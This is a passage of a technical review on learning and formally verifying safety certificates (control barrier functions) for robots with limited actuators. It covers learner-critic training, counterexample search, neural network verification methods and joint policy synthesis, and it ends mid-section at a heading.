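For most robots nobody knows what form the index should have. Liu, Liu and Dolan start with a standard index and let a network correct it. The standard index takes the specification ρ and adds enough of its time derivatives for the control to affect φ̇ directly. For the braking robot ρ = 0.5 − d. The brakes act on the distance only through the speed, so one derivative is enough:

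φ = ρ + c·ρ̇

Since ρ̇ = v, this is the linear index again, with c in place of k. Liu, Liu and Dolan call it limit-blind because its construction ignores the actuators. (Their paper states that c is negative, but they initialise it between 0 and 0.01, and only a positive c makes approaching the worker count as more dangerous than moving away.)

The learned certificate adds a squared term:

φ* = ρ + c·ρ̇ + (nn(x) − nn(xₑ))²

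The function nn is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and xₑ is a state that any reasonable safe set should contain, such as an equilibrium or a point far from every obstacle. Training adjusts c and the network's weights together. The squared term is never negative, so the network can remove states from the safe set but cannot add any that are excluded by the index that ignores actuator limits. The term is zero at xₑ, so the safe set cannot become empty.

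The safe set also requires ρ ≤ 0 as a separate condition. Otherwise, a robot 0.4 m from the worker could count as safe if it were backing away fast enough, because c·ρ̇ would be strongly negative.

The squared term lets φ* take the form the braking robot needs. If the network outputs v/√8 and c is close to zero, the added term is v²/8 and φ* is almost exactly the index derived from the stopping distance. A designer who knows the formula for stopping distance doesn't need the network, but training can find a similar correction for systems that have no such formula.

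### How the critic and the learner work

The critic, the inner loop of the learner-critic algorithm, takes 20 gradient steps per round on a batch of 500 boundary states. Half of these states are new random samples and half come from the previous round, so a search can continue beyond the 20 steps of a single round.

Sampling the boundary is awkward because the network defines it only indirectly, as the place where an output is zero. The critic picks a random point inside the safe set and another one near it, then checks whether the line between them crosses the boundary. If it does, the crossing becomes a sample. The critic then improves all of its samples in the same way:

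1. It computes the gradient of the saturation risk with respect to the state.
2. It removes the part of the gradient that points off the boundary, which leaves a direction along it.
3. It takes a small step in that direction to raise the risk.
4. Since the boundary is curved, the step ends slightly off it, and a few more gradient steps bring the state back.

The critic searches for the worst states by projected gradient ascent, as in the training of image classifiers. It passes these states to the learner, the outer loop, which takes one gradient step on a weighted sum of their risks, with more weight on the worse states. The learner's objective also includes a term that favours a large safe set.

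Liu, Liu and Dolan first tried the algorithm on a pole balanced on a cart, a system with two state variables. The critic's counterexamples clustered in states where the pole was leaning to one side and swinging further that way, which are intuitively the hardest to recover from. According to Simin Liu's slides, training took about 200 rounds and 15 minutes, and used about 10,000 counterexamples.

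The algorithm requires the condition on φ̇ only at the boundary. Many barrier-function methods impose a stricter condition at every state. Liu, Liu and Dolan expect that the algorithm would also work for this stricter condition if the critic searched the whole state space, but they did not test this.

### When the worst case gives a good gradient

The learner is trying to reduce the worst-case risk

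V(θ) = max over x of L(θ, x)

but it takes the gradient of L at the states the critic found, treating them as fixed. Changing θ also changes which state is worst, so it is not obvious that this is the right gradient.

Danskin's theorem (1966) gives conditions under which it is. If x ranges over a fixed, closed and bounded set, and L varies smoothly with θ, then the slope of V in any direction is the largest slope of L in that direction among all the states that attain the maximum. If only one state attains it, the gradient of V is the gradient of L at that state. The learner can ignore the movement of the worst state because that state maximizes L, so its movement does not change L to first order. In the braking example, the worst state is always at 2 m/s, so the gradient of −4 was exact.

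Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the gradient at any worst case gives a direction that lowers V. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. When several states tie for worst, a step that improves the result at one of them can increase V, however small the step.

To see how, suppose a certificate has two parameters p and q, both starting at zero, and two boundary states A and B with these risks:

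risk at A = 1 − 2p + q
risk at B = 1 + p − 2q

Both risks start at 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on A alone gives p = 0.2 and q = −0.1. This lowers the risk at A to 0.5 but raises the risk at B, now the worst case, to 1.4. A step of the same size on the average of the two risks gives p = q = 0.05 and lowers both to 0.95. In this linear example, following the step on A with one on B alone would also bring both risks below 1. With a neural network, steps on one risk at a time can keep undoing one another, which Liu, Liu and Dolan call deadlock.

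Latorre and colleagues' remedy is to compute the update from several adversarial examples at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how their method uses a finite set of these examples to approximate the steepest descent direction. On a standard set of small images, they found that training was more stable and robustness rose faster early on. But ordinary adversarial training still did better on networks with both ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are common components, so the theoretical flaw does not always matter in practice. Latorre and colleagues could not explain why ordinary training did better on these networks.

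The search also usually stops short of the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that people commonly stop the inner search early, and warns that the outer gradient can be misleading if the inner solution is far from optimal. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves a convergence guarantee for image classifiers that needs only an approximate worst case, and gives a test for whether the search has come close enough. However, the adversary there searches a fixed neighbourhood of each image.

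The critic searches the certificate's boundary, which moves whenever the learner changes θ. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) shows that Danskin's theorem can give the wrong derivative when the allowed set depends on the outer variable, and replaces it with a more general envelope theorem. The correct gradient has an extra term for the movement of the boundary.

The extra term was zero in the braking example because the risk there did not depend on distance. Suppose instead that the floor gets more slippery further from the worker, so that the robot can brake at 4 m/s² at 0.9 m but loses 1 m/s² of braking with every extra metre. Raising k moves the boundary outward, to where the brakes are weaker. At k = 0.2 and top speed, the true gradient is −3.6, while the learner's formula still gives −4. Liu, Liu and Dolan's update leaves the extra term out, and although the error is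 harmless here, it is not guaranteed to be small on a sharply curved boundary in ten dimensions.

They use a batch of counterexamples to guard against bad gradients. A larger batch makes the critic more likely to find a state close to the true worst one, and averaging over many states reduces deadlock and the effect of inaccurate gradients. They tested this on the ten-dimensional system by measuring how long the loss took to fall below a threshold.

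| Counterexamples per batch | Training time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Did not finish |
| 10 | 2.50 hours |
| 50 | 1.88 hours |
| 100 | 1.88 hours |
| 500 | 11.00 hours |

Training needed more than one counterexample, the number used in the textbook minimax method. Ten were enough, and using more than 50 brought no further gain in speed. Liu, Liu and Dolan attribute the slowdown at 500 mainly to the time it takes to sample so many points on the boundary.

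Batch size may explain why the reported training times differ. The main text gives about 2 hours on one graphics card, while the appendix gives an average of 14 ± 4 hours over five random starts. The appendix lists a batch size of 500, which took 11 hours in the batch-size test, while batches of 50 or 100 took just under 2 hours. Liu, Liu and Dolan do not explain the difference, so anyone planning to use the method should plan for the longer time.

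### Balancing a pendulum on a quadcopter

The main test was a simulated quadcopter with a pendulum standing on top of it. The state has ten variables: three angles for the quadcopter, two for the pendulum, and the rates at which all five change. The specification limits the combined tilt of the two bodies to 45 degrees:

ρ = γ² + β² + δ² − (π/4)²

where γ and β are the quadcopter's roll and pitch and δ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical. No motor acts on the pendulum directly. To save a falling pendulum, the quadcopter has to tilt, which uses up some of its own allowance.

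Liu, Liu and Dolan compared their certificate with two alternatives. The first was a hand-designed index with a few coefficients, which they tuned with an evolutionary search on the same objective. The second was model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short trajectory within the actuator limits and requires it to end in a small region already known to be safe.

| | Learned certificate | Hand-designed index | MPC |
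|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary states without saturation | 99.00% | 78.68% | Not measured |
| Worst saturation found | 15.19 | 29.50 | Not measured |
| Safe rollouts, no control from the task controller | 99.62% | 78.68% | 99.06% |
| Safe rollouts, stabilising controller | 99.62% | 80.28% | 99.54% |
| Safe rollouts, more aggressive controller | 99.02% | 80.28% | 99.44% |

The boundary figures come from 10,000 random boundary states. A rollout is a simulated run that starts at a random state in the safe set and ends just after it reaches the boundary. It counts as safe if the robot is still in the safe set at the end. The learned certificate did far better than the hand-designed one and about as well as MPC, although MPC did slightly better with the aggressive controller. Simin Liu's slides give somewhat lower rollout figures for the learned certificate, between 97.0% and 98.9%.

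Training aimed for a worst saturation risk of zero or less, but the learned certificate's worst value was 15.19. That is the highest value the critic found with a batch of 10,000 states and 50 steps, so the true maximum could be higher. For scale, ρ rises from −0.62 when both bodies are upright to 0 at the tilt limit, and an index rising at 15.19 per second would cover that range in 0.04 seconds. The average saturation of 1.75 must refer to the saturated states alone, because if 99% of the samples were at or below zero and none exceeded 15.19, the average over all of them could not have been more than about 0.15.

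Such bad states are rare among random samples, but a robot doesn't visit the safe set's boundary at random. Each rollout also tests only one encounter with the boundary. If each encounter succeeded independently 99.02% of the time, a robot would have only a 37% chance of staying in the safe set through 100 of them. A robot that leaves the safe set doesn't necessarily tip over, because the safe set is smaller than the allowable set. Liu, Liu and Dolan expect that such a robot will generally remain within the specification, but the rollout figures don't measure this.

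They suggest that the remaining failures come from either imperfect training or a network too small to represent a perfect certificate. The network trained successfully only after they replaced some angular velocities with linear ones as inputs, so the method still needed some human judgement. It also assumes that the designer knows the dynamics exactly and that there are no unknown disturbances.

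### How large the safe set is

A safe set that is free of saturation is still of little use if it is tiny. A quadcopter that must stay almost perfectly upright is safe, but it can't do much work. MPC had this problem in the quadcopter test, where its safe set had only 8.4% of the volume of the learned one. The MPC planner works outward from a small region that the user supplies, and in ten dimensions it did not expand far beyond that region.

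The volume comparison with the hand-designed index is unusable because it is unclear what the reported number means. The results table lists volumes as fractions of the learned set's volume, giving 0.08 for MPC but 53.87 for the hand-designed set. If 53.87 is a percentage, the hand-designed set was about half as large as the learned one, which would fit the statement that it did poorly on every measure. If it is a ratio, the set was about 54 times as large, which would fit the observation that the index hardly limits some angular velocities. The same number appears in the conference version. Even a much larger set would be no advantage, since about a fifth of its sampled boundary states saturate.

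Because the saturation risk alone does not reward a large safe set, Liu, Liu and Dolan add a term that sums

sigmoid(s(x))

over 250 sampled states, where s(x) is negative inside the safe set and positive outside. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that is steepest at zero, so it acts most strongly on states near the boundary and pulls them inside. Raising the weight of this term from 0 to 200 made the safe set 3.3 times as large at a similar loss.

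On the cart-pole, the learned set reached 95% of the largest possible volume. On the quadcopter, the learned set was smaller than the MPC set in a slice showing roll against roll velocity, so a larger set without saturation must exist. Liu, Liu and Dolan attribute the shortfall to the size term, which acts only at scattered points and can leave whole stretches of the boundary unmoved.

Cao, Fu and Bayen (2024), in *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints*, treat the size of the safe set as a separate objective. They keep the squared network term and the vertex formula, and train with two losses: the average violation of the safety condition and the average of the squared network term, which measures how much the network has shrunk the set.

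Their first attempt was a weighted sum of the two losses. It tended to produce either a network that removed almost nothing, hazardous states included, or a very small safe set. A version of the braking example behaves similarly. Suppose the learner minimises

max(0, 2 − 4k) + λ·2k

where the first term is the worst violation and the second penalises the extra distance at top speed. For any weight λ below 2 the best choice is k = 0.5, and for any weight above 2 it is k = 0. No weight gives anything in between, and a designer who sets λ slightly too high gets a certificate that ignores speed altogether.

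Cao and colleagues instead plot the two losses against each other and confine training to a band around the trade-off they want. Each update lowers both losses when training is inside the band and steers it back when it is outside. The band has to contain the best solution, whose location they estimate from a preliminary training run.

On a pendulum with two state variables, the resulting safe set closely matched the largest one, which Cao and colleagues computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, though a few of its states lay outside. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a weighted-sum version produced a set with only 14% of the volume. But they do not report how often staying in the larger set would saturate the actuators. In their simulated flights, the filter steered the quadrotor around an obstacle, which is much weaker evidence than a test of the set's boundary.

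Their method is also much faster. With the weighted sum, training on the pendulum took 1,143 seconds using 10,000 samples drawn from the state space, and 17,823 seconds using samples on the boundary. However, part of the speedup comes from averaging over random samples instead of searching for the worst state.

Other recent methods start from a Hamilton-Jacobi equation that defines the largest safe set. Manda et al. (2024), in *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, train a network to satisfy such an equation and demonstrate the method on a model of an F-16 aircraft with seven state variables. *VertexCBF* (2026) also approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi solution, using a network that cannot enlarge the allowable set. It runs parallel searches restricted to the vertices of the control set to find correct values at a sparse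 set of states, and the network learns from these values. They provide direct information about how large the safe set should be, whereas the learner-critic algorithm only rewards making the set larger.

Samanipour (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, takes the union of several invariant sets, which is larger than the sets from earlier designs on a pendulum and a cart-pole. These systems have fewer state variables than the quadcopter, but the method includes a formal proof for the whole set.

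### Several constraints at once

A robot at a workbench may need a separate safety index for each of the worker's hands, the table, the wall and other parts of its own body. Even if the actuators can satisfy each index alone, the indices can conflict, because a control that satisfies one may violate another. For example, a robot wrist between two flat obstacles moves toward one whenever it moves away from the other. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) uses such cases to argue that no choice of coefficients can practically guarantee a solution at all times for a humanoid with limited actuators in a cluttered space. Requiring a gentler response to each obstacle makes a solution more likely, but also makes the robot less sensitive to possible collisions.

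The saturation risk extends to several indices as the lowest value that any control can achieve for the fastest-rising one:

min over u in U of max over i of φ̇ᵢ(x, u)

The vertex shortcut no longer works for this quantity. Suppose u lies between −1 and 1, and two indices rise at rates u and −u. At either vertex one of them rises at rate 1, but at u = 0 neither rises, so checking only the vertices would falsely indicate saturation. The algorithm would instead have to solve a small linear program at every state, which is feasible but slower.

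Another approach avoids learning a global safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the main challenge is constructing a valid certificate under actuator limits, not using one, and uses backup barrier functions. These rely on a known emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and keep the robot in states from which the manoeuvre would succeed. The manoeuvre limits the size of the safe set, so a poor one makes the robot overcautious.

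If a certificate does saturate at run time, the filter still has to send the motors a command. Liu, Liu and Dolan's filter relaxes the safety condition by the smallest amount that makes a solution possible, which gives up the guarantee. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) also allows relaxation, but proves that its commands always stay within the actuator limits. Its filter sets the control's rate of change, and can relax the conditions on the robot's state but never the limits on the control or its rate of change. In a drone-racing evaluation, the filter found a feasible command at all 74,590 control steps, but this does not guarantee safety, which was still approximate because the barrier function was learned.

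## From finding no counterexample to proving there is none

The critic found a worst saturation risk of 15.19 for the certificate of the quadcopter with the pendulum. Even if it had found nothing above zero, the certificate would still have lacked a proof.

People use the phrase "no violations" for three different claims. The weakest is that a certificate's condition held at every state in a random sample. If it held at 10,000 random states, one can be 95% confident that violations fill less than 0.03% of the sampled volume, but not that there are none. A stronger claim is that an adversarial search for the state with the largest violation found no value above zero. The search concentrates on states where violations are more likely, but it puts no bound on what it missed. The strongest claim is that verification has produced an upper bound of zero or less on the violation across every state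 in a region, which proves that the region contains no counterexample.

### A violation that gradient search misses

Suppose the boundary of a safe set is a line of states numbered from s = 0 to s = 1, with the saturation risk

L(s) = −0.5 + 0.4·|s − 0.3| + max(0, 1 − 200·|s − 0.3|)

The last term is a narrow spike that is zero except within 0.005 of s = 0.3. The risk is 0.5 at the tip of the spike and is positive on only about 0.5% of the line, so a random sample of 100 states misses the violation 61% of the time.

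Gradient search does only a little better. Everywhere outside the spike, the risk rises in the direction away from 0.3, so the search ends at s = 0 with a risk of −0.38 or at s = 1 with a risk of −0.22. It can find the violation only if it starts inside the spike, which covers 1% of the line. A search from 100 random starting points misses it 37% of the time. The odds get much worse in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, a spike that covers 1% of the range in each dimension fills only one trillionth of the space.

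We can instead bound the function. Over the whole line, |s − 0.3| is at most 0.7, so the second term is at most 0.28. The spike is at most 1, so the risk is at most 0.78. This bound is too high to prove safety, so we split the line in half. On the right half, s is at least 0.2 away from 0.3 and the spike term is zero, so the risk is at most −0.22 and that half is safe. The left half has a bound of 0.62, so we split it again. After seven rounds of halving, only the stretch from about 0.297 to 0.305 is left. Its midpoint has a risk of 0.34, which makes it a counterexample. The method cannot miss the spike, because any interval that contains s = 0.3 has an upper bound of at least 0.5.

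But bounds can raise false alarms. If the spike were only 0.4 high, the risk would never exceed −0.1, but the bound over the whole line would still be 0.18, because it adds the highest value of each term even though these occur at different points. Two rounds of halving bring every bound below zero and complete the proof.

### How a verifier bounds a network

The same approach works for a neural network, with boxes of states in place of intervals. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through an activation function. If every input lies in a known range, the largest possible sum uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. The activation function turns the range of each sum into a range of outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. These ranges quickly become too wide because they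 ignore how the units depend on one another. CROWN, a widely used method, preserves some of this dependence by bounding each unit above and below with linear functions of the network's input.

If the bound over a box is too loose, the verifier splits the box and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) stops splitting when a box reaches a minimum size. The method is sound, meaning that any proof it produces is correct, but it is not complete, because a box still unresolved at the minimum size may contain no counterexample.

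Complete methods reason about the network exactly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents each unit's state by a variable that is 0 or 1, and the solver looks for a combination that violates the condition. If none exists, the condition holds. A network with N units can have up to 2^N combinations, although the solver can usually rule out large groups of them at once. Another exact approach checks the conditions with an SMT solver, a type of logic solver. According to Wang and colleagues, SMT solvers can handle only simple networks of around 20 neurons in one or two hidden layers.

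### Why φ̇ is harder to bound than φ

To show that every state in the safe set meets the specification, a verifier needs bounds only on the value of φ. To show that the robot can stay in the safe set, it also has to bound

φ̇ = ∇φ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

where ∇φ is the gradient of the network with respect to the state. The gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, and their entries change with x because the slopes of the activation functions do. The verifier must then multiply the gradient by the dynamics, which also vary across the box.

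Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that standard bound propagation does not handle these products. Wang and colleagues deal with them by bounding φ, its gradient and the dynamics separately, then combining the worst value of each. The resulting bound is valid but can be very loose.

The braking robot shows how loose. Its index is φ = 0.5 + v²/8 − d, and under full braking

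φ̇ = (v/4)·(−4) + (−1)·(−v) = −v + v = 0

at every speed. For speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, the first product lies between −2 and −1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the verifier bounds them separately, it can conclude only that φ̇ is at most 1. Splitting the range of speeds lowers the bound to the width of each piece, but never to zero. The index is correct, yet this method can never prove it.

Adding a margin solves the problem for speeds between 1 and 2 m/s. With φ = 0.5 + v²/7 − d, full braking gives φ̇ = −v/7, and dividing the speed range into pieces 0.125 m/s wide is fine enough for a proof. The new index requires 7 cm more distance at top speed. Wang and colleagues also train their networks to meet each condition with a small margin, which makes the safe set smaller.

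Tighter bounds can avoid some of this computation. Vertovec and colleagues bound the gradient by linear functions of the state instead of fixed numbers, and use McCormick relaxation to bound each product by linear functions too. In the braking example, linear bounds keep both terms as functions of the same v, so the terms cancel exactly. Several earlier branch-and-bound verifiers, including one by Hu and colleagues from 2024 that uses symbolic bounds on the derivative, worked only for ReLU networks, whose gradients are easier to compute because they are constant on each linear piece. Vertovec and colleagues also handle smooth activation functions, as Wang and colleagues do, and report verifying larger networks than SMT-based methods can.

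Verification is easier in one respect because one suitable control is enough. A verifier can clear a box by finding a single control that works throughout it, or split the box if different parts need different controls.

### Training on the boxes that fail

Wang and colleagues run their verifier in the outer loop. The network trains on a fixed set of random states, and every 20 epochs the verifier divides the state space into boxes and tries to prove both conditions. It adds the centre of each box that it cannot resolve to the training data. Some of these centres are not real counterexamples, but training on them probably does little harm, because the loss is designed to encourage a margin everywhere.

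They tested the method on a pendulum with two state variables and limited torque, using a network with 36 hidden units. After 200 epochs on fixed data alone, a dense set of test points still revealed violations. Training then continued with the verifier in the loop, and the verifier proved the certificate valid after 240 epochs. The whole run took 1,214 seconds. When an SMT solver replaced the box method, training reached its limit of 100 rounds after 5,312 seconds without a proof. The solver needed 1.34 seconds per counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for the box method, which finds all the unresolved boxes in one pass.

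For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a certificate with an earlier method that has no verifier. Training took only 585 seconds, but the certificate violated the condition at about 13 of a million grid points. The verified network had no violations on the same grid. Random sampling would rarely have found the earlier method's violations.

The method's main limitation is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If every box had to shrink to the minimum size, the pendulum would need about 630,000 boxes, and a robot moving among obstacles in a plane, which has four state variables, would need about 6.4 billion. Adaptive splitting avoids most of these boxes, but how many it avoids depends on the network. Wang and colleagues trained a certificate for the planar robot and used it as a safety filter during reinforcement learning. No training run with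 the filter hit an obstacle, while several runs without it did. But they report no verification result for that network, so the evidence for its safety comes from simulation and is not a proof.

### Searching first, proving later

Verifying a newly trained network is wasteful if a cheap search would find thousands of counterexamples. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore search first and verify only when the search stops finding anything. Their pipeline, Cersyve, also avoids bounding φ̇ by working in discrete time steps with a fixed control policy. The network must satisfy two conditions:

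if φ(x) ≤ 0, then x meets the specification
if φ(x) ≤ 0, then φ(next state) ≤ 0

Neither condition contains a derivative. If the dynamics and the policy are also piecewise linear, the second condition can be written as one larger ReLU network and checked with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).

Pre-training fits φ to an equation from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, using an average loss over random states. It also penalizes network units that switch on or off between neighbouring states, which leaves fewer linear pieces for the verifier to check. On a planar quadrotor, the final proof took 2.9 seconds with this penalty, while training without it ran past the two-hour limit.

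Adversarial training then starts searches from batches of 1,000 states. An ordinary gradient search gets stuck at the boundary of the safe set because the gradient points almost straight out of it. Yang and colleagues turn the search direction so that it follows the boundary. They also tested projecting every step back onto the boundary, as Liu, Liu and Dolan did for the quadcopter certificate. This method reached the limit of 100,000 iterations on four of nine tasks, while the new search succeeded on all nine. The advantage may not carry over to continuous time, where a counterexample must lie exactly on the boundary and projection may be necessary.

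The MILP solver begins verification once the search has found no counterexample for a set number of iterations. If the solver finds one, the pipeline trains on it and resumes the search. The pipeline finishes when the solver shows that no counterexample exists.

| Task | State variables | Verifications | Training after pre-training | Final proof | Share of safe states included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
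| Double integrator | 2 | 1 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1 | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 1 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 4 | 322 s | 48.2 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 2 | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 15 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

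The verification counts are the best evidence here that an unsuccessful search is not a proof. Across the nine tasks, the solver ran 30 times, each time after the search had stopped finding counterexamples. It completed a proof nine times, once per task, and found a counterexample the other 21 times. Fourteen of these were on the robot arm, the task with the most state variables. (The solver can in principle return a borderline state that violates nothing, but Yang and colleagues consider this rare.)

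The time for the final proof depends on more than the number of state variables. The proof took 5.5 seconds for the robot arm, which has six state variables, and 312 seconds for the robot dog, which has five. The arm's dynamics are linear, so its combined network has fewer pieces. The dog's dynamics come from a neural network that Yang and colleagues fitted to the behaviour of a trained walking policy.

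A certificate can be proven valid and still be useless, because an empty safe set meets both conditions. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, and in one version of the method the robot arm's verified set contained none of its safe states. To counter this, Yang and colleagues look for states that meet the specification and enter the safe set in one step, then train φ to include them. With this change, the verified set contained 40% of the arm's safe states.

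The pipeline can also fail if the search keeps finding counterexamples that training cannot remove, the solver runs out of time, or the safe set vanishes. Yang and colleagues expect these problems to persist as the number of state variables grows.

### Training on the bound itself

Training can lower an upper bound on the true worst value, as COAP does for classifiers, instead of lowering the worst value that a search finds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to certificates, and a training loss of zero proves that no counterexample exists.

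Their systems have no control input, so the certificate only has to show that no trajectory from a given set of starting states reaches a given unsafe set. The loss has three parts:

- the amount by which the lower bound of φ over the unsafe set falls short of a small positive number
- the amount by which the upper bound of φ over the starting set exceeds zero
- the amount by which the upper bound of φ̇ on the boundary exceeds a small negative number

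Each epoch, the method recomputes where the boundary could be. It splits the state space, discards the parts where φ provably cannot be zero and covers the rest with zonotopes. A zonotope is a convex shape such as a parallelogram or a hexagon with parallel opposite sides. Unlike a box, it can represent how variables depend on one another. All the bounds are differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce them. If the total loss reaches zero, every condition holds, without the need for a separate verifier.

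Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, running training from ten random starts on each. Every run succeeded, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 70% of runs on a six-variable system and 80% on an eight-variable one. It was slower on nine of the 13 systems, but on one with exponential dynamics it took 0.1 seconds while their method took 19.

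The success with nine state variables is weaker evidence for neural certificates in high dimensions than it appears, because the certificate was a single linear layer for every system with four or more variables. In those systems, φ was a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, so its gradient was constant, which removes the hardest part of bounding φ̇. On a linear system with four state variables, a linear certificate succeeded in every run and took about a second. Networks with one nonlinear layer succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on how finely the method divided the boundary, and networks with two succeeded in 30% to 50%. Successful runs with nonlinear layers took between 47 and 440 seconds on average. Kranzlmüller and colleagues also chose the network and settings separately for each system, so the 100% success rate applies to the method after tuning.

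| | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kranzlmüller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with a reported proof | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| State variables | 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 9 |
| Control | Any allowed control | Fixed policy | None |
| Success | Proof completed | Proof on all nine tasks | Proof in all ten runs on each system |
| Time | 1,214 s | 29 to 859 s after pre-training | 0.5 to 19 s on average |

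The times come from different computers and problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Wang and colleagues solve the hardest version of the problem, because their certificate lets a filter choose any control that meets the condition. A certificate for a fixed policy can count a state as safe only if that policy keeps it safe, even if a better policy exists. Set-based training is promising for a robot that has limited actuators and needs a safety filter, but its published tests do not yet cover that problem.

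### Accepting a partial proof

For a complicated controller, a complete proof may be out of reach. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, propose measuring how much of the boundary remains uncertified. An almost-barrier function with parameter ε separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, and satisfies the condition on φ̇ everywhere on its boundary except on a part C with

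area of C / area of the boundary ≤ ε

An ordinary barrier function is the case where C is empty.

Qin and colleagues applied the method to neural controllers that steer a car along a track. They certified 99% of the boundary for a simple model of the car's motion, 86% for a model that includes inertia and sideways slip, and 91% for TORCS, a detailed racing simulator. They argue that a partial proof is useful because an all-or-nothing test would have rejected all three controllers without showing how close each came or where the problem was. An almost-barrier function also shows which parts of the boundary remain in doubt, so a run-time monitor can work backward from those parts and alert a human driver before the car can reach them.

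But the percentages are not probabilities of staying safe. Suppose a certificate for the braking robot holds on its whole boundary except at speeds between 1.98 and 2 m/s. That is 1% of the speed range, but a task controller that always approaches at top speed will reach the boundary there every time. An optimizer that learns to save time may end up there without anyone intending it, and an adversary could steer the robot there. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their relaxed condition no longer implies safety in the standard sense.

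The monitor is reasonable for a car with an attentive driver and enough warning, but less convincing for a robot arm half a metre from a worker. Removing every state that could lead to C would restore the guarantee, but the smaller set would need its own proof that the robot can stay inside it. Partial certification is therefore more useful for comparing controllers and finding weak points than for deciding that a robot is safe. Even for those uses it can be too pessimistic, since a safe state may go uncertified because its bound is loose.

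Even the certified parts depend on assumptions about the simulator. Qin and colleagues estimate φ̇ from the change in φ between consecutive simulated states, so they do not need the car's equations. They assume that the dynamics do not change too abruptly around each sample. Simulator runs alone cannot establish this, because an abrupt change could lie between two samples.

### What a proof still assumes

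Verification proves that a mathematical condition follows from a model, so a correct proof may not apply to a real robot that differs from the model. For the braking robot, the model assumes brakes that can slow it at 4 m/s². If worn brakes can slow it at only 3.6 m/s², φ rises at 0.2 m/s at top speed even under full braking. A robot that starts braking 1.0 m from the worker then stops 0.44 m away, inside the 0.5 m limit.

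Learned models of the dynamics make this gap harder to see. In seven of Yang and colleagues' nine tasks, the dynamics or the specification is nonlinear, so they replaced it with an approximating ReLU network. The proofs for these tasks apply to the approximations. They leave the approximation error to future work and say that verification must account for it before the method is ready for real robots. Wang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because they allow the bounds on the dynamics to come from sampling. If a sampled range is too narrow, the proof is invalid.

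The model also includes assumptions about timing. A continuous-time certificate assumes that the controller can react instantly, but a robot that updates its control every 10 milliseconds moves 2 cm between updates at 2 m/s. Wang and colleagues describe this gap as an open problem. Discrete-time conditions like those in Cersyve match a digital controller better, but they check the specification only at the time steps.

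A proof also covers only the region that the verifier examined. If the designer verified the braking robot's certificate for speeds up to 2 m/s and someone later raises the speed limit to 2.5 m/s, the certificate is unproven at the new speeds. The specification can also be incomplete. If it requires a minimum distance only from the worker's hand, the robot can provably obey it and still hit the worker's elbow with its arm.

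## Learning the control policy and the certificate together

Most of the proofs so far assumed a model of the robot, and some also assumed a trained control policy. A designer who has neither faces a circular problem. A certificate is valid only if some policy can satisfy its condition at every state, but designers usually train a safe policy under a valid certificate. For the braking robot, the designer cannot tell whether k = 0.2 is large enough without knowing how hard the robot can brake. But without a good k, the designer does not know at what distance the robot should learn to start braking.

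Joint synthesis learns the control policy and the safety certificate at the same time. Haitong Ma, Changliu Liu and colleagues developed a method called FAC-SIS for this in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*. FAC (feasible actor-critic) is their earlier algorithm for training a policy under safety constraints, and SIS stands for safety index synthesis. The method needs no equations of motion because the policy learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that earn more reward.

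### A constraint at every state

FAC-SIS works in discrete time steps. If the policy's action takes the robot from state x to state x′, the safe action constraint requires

φ(x′) < max(φ(x) − η, 0)

where η ≥ 0 sets how quickly a robot outside the safe set must return. From inside the safe set, the next state must also be inside. From well outside, φ must fall by more than η at each step. The certificate is valid if every state has at least one action that satisfies the constraint.

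The size of a violation at x is

g(x) = φ(x′) − max(φ(x) − η, 0)

and the policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping g(x) below zero at every state. Standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning cannot express this, because they limit only the expected cost over all states, not the cost at each one.

### How the multipliers find faults in the certificate

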